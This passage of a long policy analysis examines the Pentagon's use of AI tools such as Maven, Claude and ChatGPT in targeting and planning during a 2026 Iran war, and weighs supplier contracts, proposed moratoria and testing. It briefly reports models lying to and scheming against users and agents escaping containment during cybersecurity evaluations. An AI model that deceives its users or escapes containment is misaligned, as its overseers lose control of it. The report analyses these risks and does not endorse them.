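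Supporters also point to work that people cannot do unaided. Mande and Allen quote an executive at the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Without software, nobody would look at most of them. Faster analysis can also be useful in a war, as it was in Ukraine. With Maven's help, the XVIII Airborne Corps passed as many as 267 possible targets to Ukrainian forces in one day. In *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from the military's own news service, DVIDS, a sergeant major in the Army's V Corps credits Maven with better decisions as well as faster ones, but this is his opinion and he gives no measurements to support it.

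Some of Maven's developers go further and argue that AI would save civilians. Google left the project after its employees protested, and one developer blamed that resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which he believed better software would have prevented. A Google engineer who had opposed the project told Manson that people who make this promise "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks her complaint goes too far, because software could notice civilians whom a tired analyst had missed. But he notes that cheaper and faster targeting could lead commanders to carry out more strikes, so total deaths could rise even if each strike became more accurate.

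The report could address this argument more fully. Toh and Ayoub describe many ways AI can fail, but only the tank figures compare it with people doing the same job. People also fail, and the soldiers in that comparison misidentified 16 of every 100 tanks. A fair assessment would compare a team using Maven with an equally experienced team without it, and count missed targets and wrongly chosen ones separately.

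The need for speed is also a poor argument for cutting the testing office. Testing can delay a useful system, but commanders cannot know whether a system is useful without testing it. The June memorandum partly reflects this by calling for a dedicated AI test range for national security. Whether the range resolves the Brennan Center's concerns will depend on who runs it, whether they can test the companies' models independently, and whether Congress sees the results.

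## Other assessments of AI in targeting and mission planning

On the day of the May agreements, Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in an Associated Press story, carried by SecurityWeek, that AI can help command-centre staff by summarising information or searching surveillance feeds for possible targets. She asked how the Pentagon could introduce such tools quickly while making sure that operators are trained to use them and "don't over trust them".

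Anthropic had a similar worry, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026). The company feared that people without the training to evaluate Claude's output would use it. One Anthropic official was most concerned about uses for which the company had not validated the model.

Training on this scale will be difficult because the number of Maven users roughly doubled between January and September. A short course can teach officers that language models invent facts, but it is much harder to teach busy officers to spot a single invented fact in an otherwise accurate summary. Toner was answering a reporter's questions and did not claim to know how much training would be enough.

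### Human Rights Watch's call for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva in June, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Before lifting it, states would have to ensure that people keep meaningful control, at a speed and scale they can cope with, and that the systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Militaries could not feed the systems data gathered by violating human rights.

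Human Rights Watch's case for the moratorium is mainly legal. The laws of war require attackers to verify that a target is military, to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch argues that attackers can do this only if they can foresee how their tools will behave. Militaries often can't, because they are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. Human Rights Watch also draws on its own research into four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza, but for Iran it relies on press reports about Maven and Claude.

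Questioning a language model may reveal less than questioning a human analyst, even if, as a defender of the Pentagon could argue, analysts are also unpredictable and nobody can directly observe their reasoning. A commander can ask an analyst where a claim came from and how sure they are. A model can also generate answers to those questions, but they may not describe how it produced the claim.

Human Rights Watch makes a better argument about time. Whether a precaution is "feasible" depends partly on how much time the attacker has. Human Rights Watch argues that if a military chooses a method that leaves little time for checking, it cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The argument applies even if the software is accurate. It also fits the reports about Minab, where commanders allegedly passed over warnings about old intelligence in their hurry to supply targets.

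The moratorium is harder to interpret. A list of targets that Maven has proposed and ranked is clearly a basis for targeting decisions, but a two-line summary that an officer reads alongside ten other documents may not be. Read broadly, the moratorium would stop much of what Maven does, but the Pentagon could read it narrowly and claim that it already complies, because a person makes every decision. A moratorium also might not have saved the school in Minab, since planners working without AI could have found the same false label in the database.

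### A fictional strike in six stages

Military secrecy makes it hard for researchers to show how AI errors affect real strikes. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive website that Airwars made with the AI Now Institute and published in July 2026, uses a fictional story instead. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps from finding a target to checking the result of the strike.

In the story, an army's software detects unmarked trucks at a disused community centre in enemy territory. The army tracks every phone that enters the area, and one of them sends a text message. A program's translation includes the words "launching soon". The army's analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Another program matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as an enemy fighter.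 The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, including social media posts, phone contacts and camera footage, and skips some of it before confirming the score. A drone then films people loading what the software identifies as crates, and the analyst urgently recommends a strike.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that each algorithm in such a chain has its own flaws and passes them on to the next. If five programs in a row are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right only 59 per cent of the time.

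Extra programs can also reduce errors if they check each other independently. If two such programs each mistake one civilian in ten for a fighter, both will be wrong about the same civilian only once in a hundred cases. But in Christo's case, language models translated both the text message and the posts, so a single weakness in handling the dialect could produce two pieces of evidence that seem to confirm each other.

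Antipov (2026), in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге*, an article about the study on a Russian technology site, reports that in some operations three of the six stages of a strike were fully automatic, while people took part directly in two and partly supervised another. The headline, which states that AI already runs four of the six stages, overstates AI's role by counting the partly supervised stage as AI's. According to Antipov, the study took these figures from a recent book on US military AI. The book is probably Katrina Manson's, and its six stages may not match the study's, because Airwars and the AI Now Institute devised their own sequence instead of copying a military one.

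The count is also a poor summary of the study's argument. People are involved throughout the invented story up to the recommendation to strike, but they have too little time or information to change much. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher and co-author of the study, makes this point in Antipov's article, where she criticises the phrase "human in the loop" for creating a false sense of control. Adding an officer to every stage would improve the count, but it would not make Christo safer if each officer had only three minutes.

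An invented story can show how a mistake could happen, but not how often it does. Khlaaf offers one real example, from an Associated Press investigation of Israel's use of AI in Gaza. A language model mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as referring to a payload, which put people on a target list. Someone caught the mistake, so the example also shows that human review can work. On Iran, Khlaaf said the Pentagon had confirmed that it used Claude to make targeting decisions, but officials had publicly confirmed only that it used AI tools.

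Antipov writes that the study recommends evaluating the whole set of connected systems, not one drone or algorithm at a time. Such an evaluation could be done alongside a moratorium but does not require one.

### The case for careful adoption

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see the greatest untapped value in planning. One of their two case studies is about keeping artillery supplied with ammunition. Maven helps artillery units fire faster, so they also run out of ammunition sooner. Planners have to forecast what each unit will need, find out what it has left, order more, and work out how to deliver it. The units' stock reports are reputedly incomplete and inaccurate, and staff coordinate much of the work by voice, email and chat.

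Maven already contains the planned targets. If it also had current data on stocks, vehicles and roads, it could keep a draft order up to date and produce a delivery plan in minutes for people to review. They could use the time saved to respond faster or compare more options. A mistake in the order or plan could leave soldiers without shells in a battle, but it is unlikely to put a school on a target list.

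Their other case study covers the 72-hour cycle for planned air strikes, which dates from the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one author saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly grow frustrated with the cycle because he had to wait three or four days to move a few dozen known targets up the list. Faster scheduling would have helped him, but it would also have left less time to notice whether any of those targets had changed.

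Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimated the time savings using military doctrine, a dissertation on air-planning staff and the methods of delivery companies. They hope for gains like those in the comparison of 20 people with 2,000, which did not measure errors. They also list many of the same risks as the critics, including that officers may stop double-checking information because they assume the software "already cross-checks everything". Studies have also linked heavy reliance on AI tools to lower scores for critical thinking, though this correlation does not show that the tools caused the difference.

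They first recommend making the necessary data available. They also want the Pentagon to copy the XVIII Airborne Corps' practice of having operators and software engineers work together, and to send teams to help combatant commands evaluate the tools. Finally, they recommend deploying the software in command centres during real operations, so that staff gain experience and engineers get feedback.

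This last recommendation conflicts with the position of Human Rights Watch, which writes that gradual improvement "cannot be conducted on the battlefield, against real persons and objects". The conflict is small for ammunition deliveries but much larger for air strikes. One compromise would be to run new targeting software alongside the existing staff in a real operation, without letting it influence orders, and compare the results. Engineers would still get realistic feedback, but the commander would get no immediate benefit, which is probably why a military at war would be tempted to skip this step.

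The Center for a New American Security also favours using AI while managing its risks. Its April article in Foreign Policy argues that the dangers go well beyond autonomous weapons. General-purpose models fail in unfamiliar ways, are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, and have been shown to lie to and scheme against their users. The article predicts that militaries will next adopt AI agents, which act as well as advise, for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations.

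Agents would weaken the usual reassurance that humans make the decisions. An officer can review a bad recommendation before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted. The warning looked more pressing after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed over the summer that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations, as a later paper from the same think tank noted. OpenAI and Google are both on the Pentagon's May list.

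### How planning errors differ from targeting errors

A targeting error usually concerns a particular place or person. If missiles hit a school, investigators can use bodies, fragments and satellite images to trace the strike back to the false record. A planning error can affect a whole operation without making any single strike look wrong.

Suppose planners use a language model to estimate how quickly an enemy can repair a bombed runway. The model's estimate is three days, based on a report about a different type of runway, so the planners schedule a new attack every third day. The enemy actually repairs the runway in one day and flies from it for the next two. A review of each strike would find nothing wrong, because every bomb hits the right runway and no civilians die. If commanders eventually notice the problem, they may blame the bombs, the pilots or the enemy's skill before they check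 the estimate in the old planning document.

There are other dangers besides false assumptions like this. A model that drafts three possible plans may leave out a fourth that an experienced officer would have preferred, and reviewers comparing the three may not notice the omission. A summary can mislead even if every sentence has a source. If the original report described a militia as "possibly" willing to surrender, leaving out "possibly" could change the plan. Models can also strengthen a planner's existing beliefs by supplying what Defense One (2026) quoted as "confirmatory evidence, increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

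The best public example of this kind of risk comes from the Iran war, though it did not involve a strike. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military in the spring, describing a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts that CNN's sources called the report "entirely false". They said that an analyst had used AI and misidentified the cargo, and that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One source believed the incident had almost started a war with China.

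Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that long before AI, bad intelligence officers failed to mention uncertainty or to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while making the source of the data harder to see.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but he acknowledges that CNN's report does not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The analyst might have accepted a false answer without checking it, or misread a correct answer to a badly worded question. Better training could help with either problem, but a more accurate model would help mainly with the first.

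The incident also shows a gap in the proposed moratorium. Boarding a ship is not obviously a "targeting decision", so a military could comply and still nearly start a war because of an AI-assisted report. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns more generally that treating military uses of AI such as logistics as ordinary office technology could limit public debate about how they shape operations. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone cites more than 200 uses of AI.

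Planning has some advantages because staff often have days to review a plan and argue about its assumptions before anyone acts on it. They could also ask a second model or a group of officers to plan the same operation without seeing the first model's answer. The Pentagon's several new suppliers would be useful for this, although models trained on similar text may miss the same problems.

### Can tests of a model show that its use is lawful?

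Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, argue in *Testing the Limits* that current tests of language models cannot establish this. Their August 2026 post on Opinio Juris says that AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover the laws of war or military decision support.

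More tests by the companies would be of limited help. A company could ask a model thousands of questions about the Geneva Conventions, or count how many hospitals it recognised in photographs. A bad score would be a good reason not to use the model for targeting, but passing would not prove that its use is lawful, because the law applies to what commanders and their staff do with the information. An officer might, for example, dismiss a model's correct warning that a building could be a school.

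It is even harder to test how a model weighs civilian harm against military advantage, because the advantage depends on the wider campaign. Competent lawyers can disagree about the same strike, so there is often no correct answer to grade the model against.

Shoker and Dorsey want militaries to test people and machines together, including the data, the screens, the chain of command and the pace of work. Militaries could do this through an exercise with planted errors and a comparison team working without AI. The organisers would need to plant a false assumption in a planning document as well as a wrong target, and run the exercise at different speeds. The Pentagon would have to repeat it whenever a supplier replaced the model.

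This would give commanders evidence about how much they can rely on the system and how much time their staff need, though even this would not prove that a particular strike was lawful. It would also help with the foreseeability problem that Human Rights Watch raised.

The Pentagon reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. The figure comes from its annual report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified it and that faster work is not necessarily better. They are right that the figure measures the wrong thing, because the time saved is an improvement only if staff still find the same schools and clinics as before.

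Shoker and Dorsey also argue that better technology can raise the legal standard. A military may have less excuse for not checking every target against recent public maps if it owns software that makes this feasible. This argument could support faster adoption of some AI tools, although Shoker and Dorsey use it to criticise how the Pentagon has deployed them.

Shoker and Dorsey mainly propose making states prove, before deploying a system, that it can operate within the law. Currently, the public has to show afterwards that the system caused harm. Their account of the evidence from Iran is less reliable. They write that the United States credits AI with generating about 1,000 targets a day there, but US forces struck that many on the first day and far fewer per day on average after that.

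### Where critics and supporters agree

Critics and supporters propose different remedies, but both accept that AI can speed up military work, that people tend to trust it too much, and that having a person approve each strike is not enough if that person cannot check the information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI could reduce or increase civilian harm, depending largely on how well it is implemented and how well people oversee it. The Brennan Center, which supports stricter safeguards, could accept most of that assessment.

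Experts disagree about how much reassurance human control provides. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. Khlaaf considers a similar distinction, between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, "pretty superficial in practice", because a hurried officer may simply approve what the software proposes. An exercise with planted errors could test whether Deptula's distinction holds in practice by measuring how many of the errors officers catch at wartime speed.

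The two sides would disagree more sharply if AI halved the number of civilians killed per strike but allowed a military to carry out three times as many strikes. Total civilian deaths would then rise by 50 per cent. Supporters could point to the greater precision of each strike and argue that a faster campaign might end the war sooner. Critics could point to the additional deaths and reply that nobody knows whether the faster campaign would shorten the war.

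The existing evidence does not show whether using AI in targeting increases or reduces harm to civilians. Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, but that count does not show whether more or fewer civilians would have died without AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia, from December 2017, reduced harm to civilians, and reported that harm rose after Maven was introduced. The timing alone does not show that Maven was responsible, because the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed.

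Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in 2019. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it. A test that measured only vehicle detection would count this as a success.

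To compare strikes with and without AI, researchers would need to know which strikes used it. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific air strikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Recording which tools contributed to each target would take far fewer resources than most of the proposed remedies. Human Rights Watch already wants such systems to be traceable, and the evaluation teams that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend would need the same information.

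## What is known of the limits in the agreements

No published term of the May agreements requires a record of which AI tools contributed to each target, though the Pentagon could use its contracts to require one. The published terms mostly concern surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, and they come from only a few of the eight companies. The two operations also exposed the military's dependence on a single supplier. More is known about that problem because officials have talked openly about replacing Claude.

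### Replacing Claude

In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month to start replacing the Anthropic products then used in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If he was right, the replacement began only after the April ceasefire, and staff had Claude throughout the first 38 days of the war.

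Engineers had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any new model had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved, and that everything in Maven had moved "months ago". Vincent reported that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. OpenAI's tools were not yet running on the classified networks on 1 May, so Maven's users must have received ChatGPT after the announcement.

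The Pentagon seems to have stopped using Anthropic's products in early October, about a month after its own 180-day deadline. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, reports that the Pentagon confirmed to the BBC that it had stopped. The South Korean site iNews24 dates the BBC's report to 5 October. Both sites summarise the same report, so they amount to one confirmation.

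The BBC's sources also said that staff kept using Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that Maven had moved months earlier. Analysts may have used Claude for intelligence work outside Maven, in the last tenth of the migration. Michael may also have counted Maven as finished once the new models were available, even if some staff still had Claude. Either way, the May suppliers took over gradually, while Claude was still in use during the war.

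Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no measurements, and he had helped to push Anthropic out. He also did not compare accuracy, which matters more than speed when the software proposes targets.

### What more suppliers can and cannot solve

Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one withdraws, has an outage or falls behind its rivals. Michael called relying on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any supplier's model might fail to keep up. This is a good argument, and it does not depend on the raid on Caracas.

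The protection depends on having a second model installed, approved and tested before anyone needs it. If the second company had a contract but its model was not yet connected to Maven, commanders would be in roughly the same position as in February.

Not all eight companies can replace Claude, either. Some mainly supply chips or host other companies' models, and Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that Reflection had not publicly released any AI model. Michael described the use of only two new models in Maven, ChatGPT and Grok. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added the same two to GenAI.mil, alongside Google's Gemini, at the end of August, but that platform is for unclassified work.

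Maven still comes mainly from Palantir, which is not on the May list. If the Pentagon fell out with Palantir, it would have to replace the software that holds the targets, the maps and the approval process, which would be much harder than replacing a language model within that software.

Having more suppliers does little to help the people who check the output, and may make their job harder at first. Scientific American noted that every AI model fails in its own way. Suppose one model tends to leave words such as "possibly" out of its summaries, and officers have learned to look for them in the original report. Its replacement keeps those words but sometimes confuses the dates of two satellite images. Looking for missing words won't catch that mistake, and the officers may not discover the new weakness until it has misled someone.

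The easier it is for the Pentagon to replace a supplier, the less influence that supplier has over how the military uses its model. Warren's letter quotes a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations about "any lawful use". People who think a company should not set limits on the military will welcome suppliers having less influence, but limits must then come from law and from the Pentagon's own rules, and the government loosened some of those rules in the same year.

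### "Lawful operational use"

The only limit in the Pentagon's announcement is the phrase "lawful operational use". It excludes violations of the laws of war, but US forces already had to obey those laws.

The phrase also leaves a lot open. As Warren noted, no US law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The laws of war set no minimum time for reviewing a target and no maximum error rate for software. The Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide first whether a use is lawful, and they do so in secret, so a supplier might never learn of a decision it would dispute.

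At least one company obtained more specific terms. A person familiar with its agreement told the Associated Press that there should be human oversight of any mission in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and that the military must use the tools in ways consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The person was not authorised to speak publicly, and the Associated Press's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026) does not name the company. The article also paraphrases the terms, and "should" and "must" can have very different effects in a contract.

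Google's terms are less clear. Google signed its agreement on Monday 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter, while some of its researchers were protesting it. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Google had amended its existing contract and would provide access through an API, which lets the Pentagon's software send requests to Google's models. Many other details were unclear, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

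### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI has disclosed the most. It published part of its contract on 28 February, the day after reaching the agreement, and later told the Associated Press that its May deal was the same one. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

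The contract language is weaker than the second red line. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and forbids using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The clause adds no requirement for human control beyond those rules, and the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack. Bloomberg Government noted that Sam Altman's public promise of "human responsibility for the use of force" also stopped short of Anthropic's ban and stayed close to existing policy.

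Anthropic had apparently rejected terms with a similar weakness. Bloomberg's source said that the Pentagon's last offer included some of the company's wording, but that Anthropic thought the offer would still let the department set the restrictions aside when the department considered that necessary.

OpenAI says that later changes in policy will not matter, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts that this appears to be wrong. The published wording gives that argument some support. The sentence about testing autonomous systems gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. This could matter because President Trump ordered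 a review of the directive in June.

Besides the wording of its agreement, OpenAI relies on running its models only in cloud data centres, not on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That may be true of a drone that has lost its radio link, though Bloomberg pointed out that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making too. The restriction makes no difference to target lists, because staff in a command centre can use a model in a distant data centre.

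OpenAI also says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, which it can update itself. These include classifiers, programs that check whether a use crosses a red line. This is surprising because Michael feared that Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has more continuing control over its safeguards than Anthropic had. The Pentagon may have obtained assurances that are not public, or it may have trusted OpenAI more.

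The classifiers could still give OpenAI information about the use of its models that Anthropic could not get about Claude. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know. A classifier might detect a request to rank 40 sites for attack, but not whether the officer who read the answer then spent ten minutes or two seconds on each site. Neither amount of time would cross one of OpenAI's red lines.

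One of OpenAI's lesser-known terms may have more effect on targeting. In an update on 2 March, the company said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit presumably covers the Defense Intelligence Agency, a Pentagon intelligence agency that helps develop targets, but probably not the intelligence staff at Central Command, who work for a military command. The contract language that OpenAI quoted in the update concerns domestic surveillance and does not include this promise.

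### Why software that recommends targets may fall outside

Suppose a language model in Maven proposes 60 sites, an officer approves 50 of them, and aircraft and cruise missiles hit the approved coordinates. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons does not apply, because no weapon chose its own target. OpenAI's contract also forbids the system to "assume other high-stakes decisions" that require a person's approval. That provision does not apply either, because the officer made the decision and the model only supplied a recommendation.

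The unnamed company's clause might cover more, because someone could argue that software compiling a target list by itself is acting semi-autonomously. But the clause calls for human oversight, and the Pentagon could say the officer provided it. As the Associated Press describes it, the clause does not specify how long the officer must review the list, what evidence the officer must see, or whether anyone must check the age of the intelligence. The full contract may define oversight more strictly.

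As reported, the strike in Minab would not clearly have breached the clause on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's published terms, even if the military had been using a model under those terms. Maven reportedly recommended the school because of an old database entry, but the available accounts describe a person making the final decision.

Anthropic's two conditions would not have changed how officers review a list of recommended targets either, even if the Pentagon had accepted both. The official who complained to Axios about grey areas had a point, because the line between recommending and deciding is less clear when the person deciding is in a hurry.

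Some uses come closer to the limits. Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI joined a Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, in which its models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. The company said this complied with its usage policy. The competition is separate from the classified agreement, but it shows that OpenAI thinks a model can be part of an autonomous system without directing it.

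A clause that did cover recommended targets could require staff to verify the underlying intelligence again before approving one. OpenAI's contract requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions, but only for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Extending that requirement to targeting software would change the wording slightly but have a large practical effect.

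The Pentagon could reasonably object that rules about how officers work belong in military regulations, not in suppliers' contracts. A dozen contracts might each contain different rules, and an officer using three models at once could hardly follow them all. Regulations would apply to every model, and Congress could examine them. But this objection is persuasive only if the regulations exist and commanders follow them under pressure.

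### Senator Warren's letter

In a letter dated 6 July, Warren asked for the full terms of all eight agreements and any changes proposed during the negotiations. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies terms that it had refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as on 28 February. OpenAI's account suggests they differed slightly, since the company announced the extra language on surveillance on 2 March.

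Warren mentions the Iran war only briefly. She writes that the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI, "including as part of President Trump's illegal war in Iran", but gives no evidence about what AI did there. She also infers from Michael's talk of "absolute decision superiority" that the Pentagon means to use the new tools to select targets. Hegseth's remark to senators in April about AI and targeting would have been a stronger basis for that inference.

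Her most useful question is whether the Pentagon uses AI "at any stage" of target selection, which tools it uses, and how it validates their accuracy. She put the question under the heading of fully autonomous weapons, but an answer would also cover recommendations. She also asked how the Pentagon compares different companies' models for the same task. With several suppliers, someone has to make that comparison, and users' preferences are a poor substitute for it.

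Warren objected that the Pentagon measured success by how much its employees used AI. In its announcement, the Pentagon boasted that 1.3 million people had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. One official later told Vincent that staff who brought in work they had not run through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office". The official was talking about the unclassified platform and wanted people to learn a new skill. Still, such a rule rewards people for using the software, whether or not they check what it produces.

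She asked for answers by 20 July. She had already written to Hegseth about the subject in March. The Intercept did not mention any reply when it wrote about the contracts seven weeks after her deadline.

### The records The Intercept obtained

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They concern the July 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. In September The Intercept had only one contract covering work on the classified networks, OpenAI's of 27 February, and was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

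The records therefore include the May agreements only in part. They contain OpenAI's, but no classified-network terms for the other seven companies.

The government completely redacted the "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI contract. The section could contain rules on human review or deal with who maintains the software. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents it received, but that is weak evidence about the two companies' classified agreements, which The Intercept was still waiting to see.

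A readable part of the contract allows OpenAI's engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands such as the one running the war in Iran. OpenAI has presented its security-cleared employees as an additional safeguard, and an engineer in a command centre might well notice a misuse that a classifier would miss. But under the clause, their job is to help the military install and use the system, which is different from supervising it.

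Under the 2025 agreements, the companies also forecast risks from their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The Pentagon has good reason to ask the companies, because they know their models best, but it would need someone else to check their answers, particularly about mistakes that would make a product harder to sell.

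Another document, whose status as a contract is disputed, called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said the document was a draft, that it had rejected this wording, and that the Pentagon had removed it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said several days later that it was not final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of an amendment with the same number as the disputed document.

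OpenAI's explanation is plausible because agencies do release the wrong file, and both parties now deny that the wording is in force. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only "active" contracts. The February contract has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted the text under it.

The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, even though it is a draft. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a model that refused such requests inside Maven would be of little use. Fewer refusals would make the model more dependable for commanders, and dependability was one of Michael's concerns after the raid. The officer reading the answer would also have to do more of the checking. The government's lawyer promised to release the correct version of the document but had no "definitive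 timeline".
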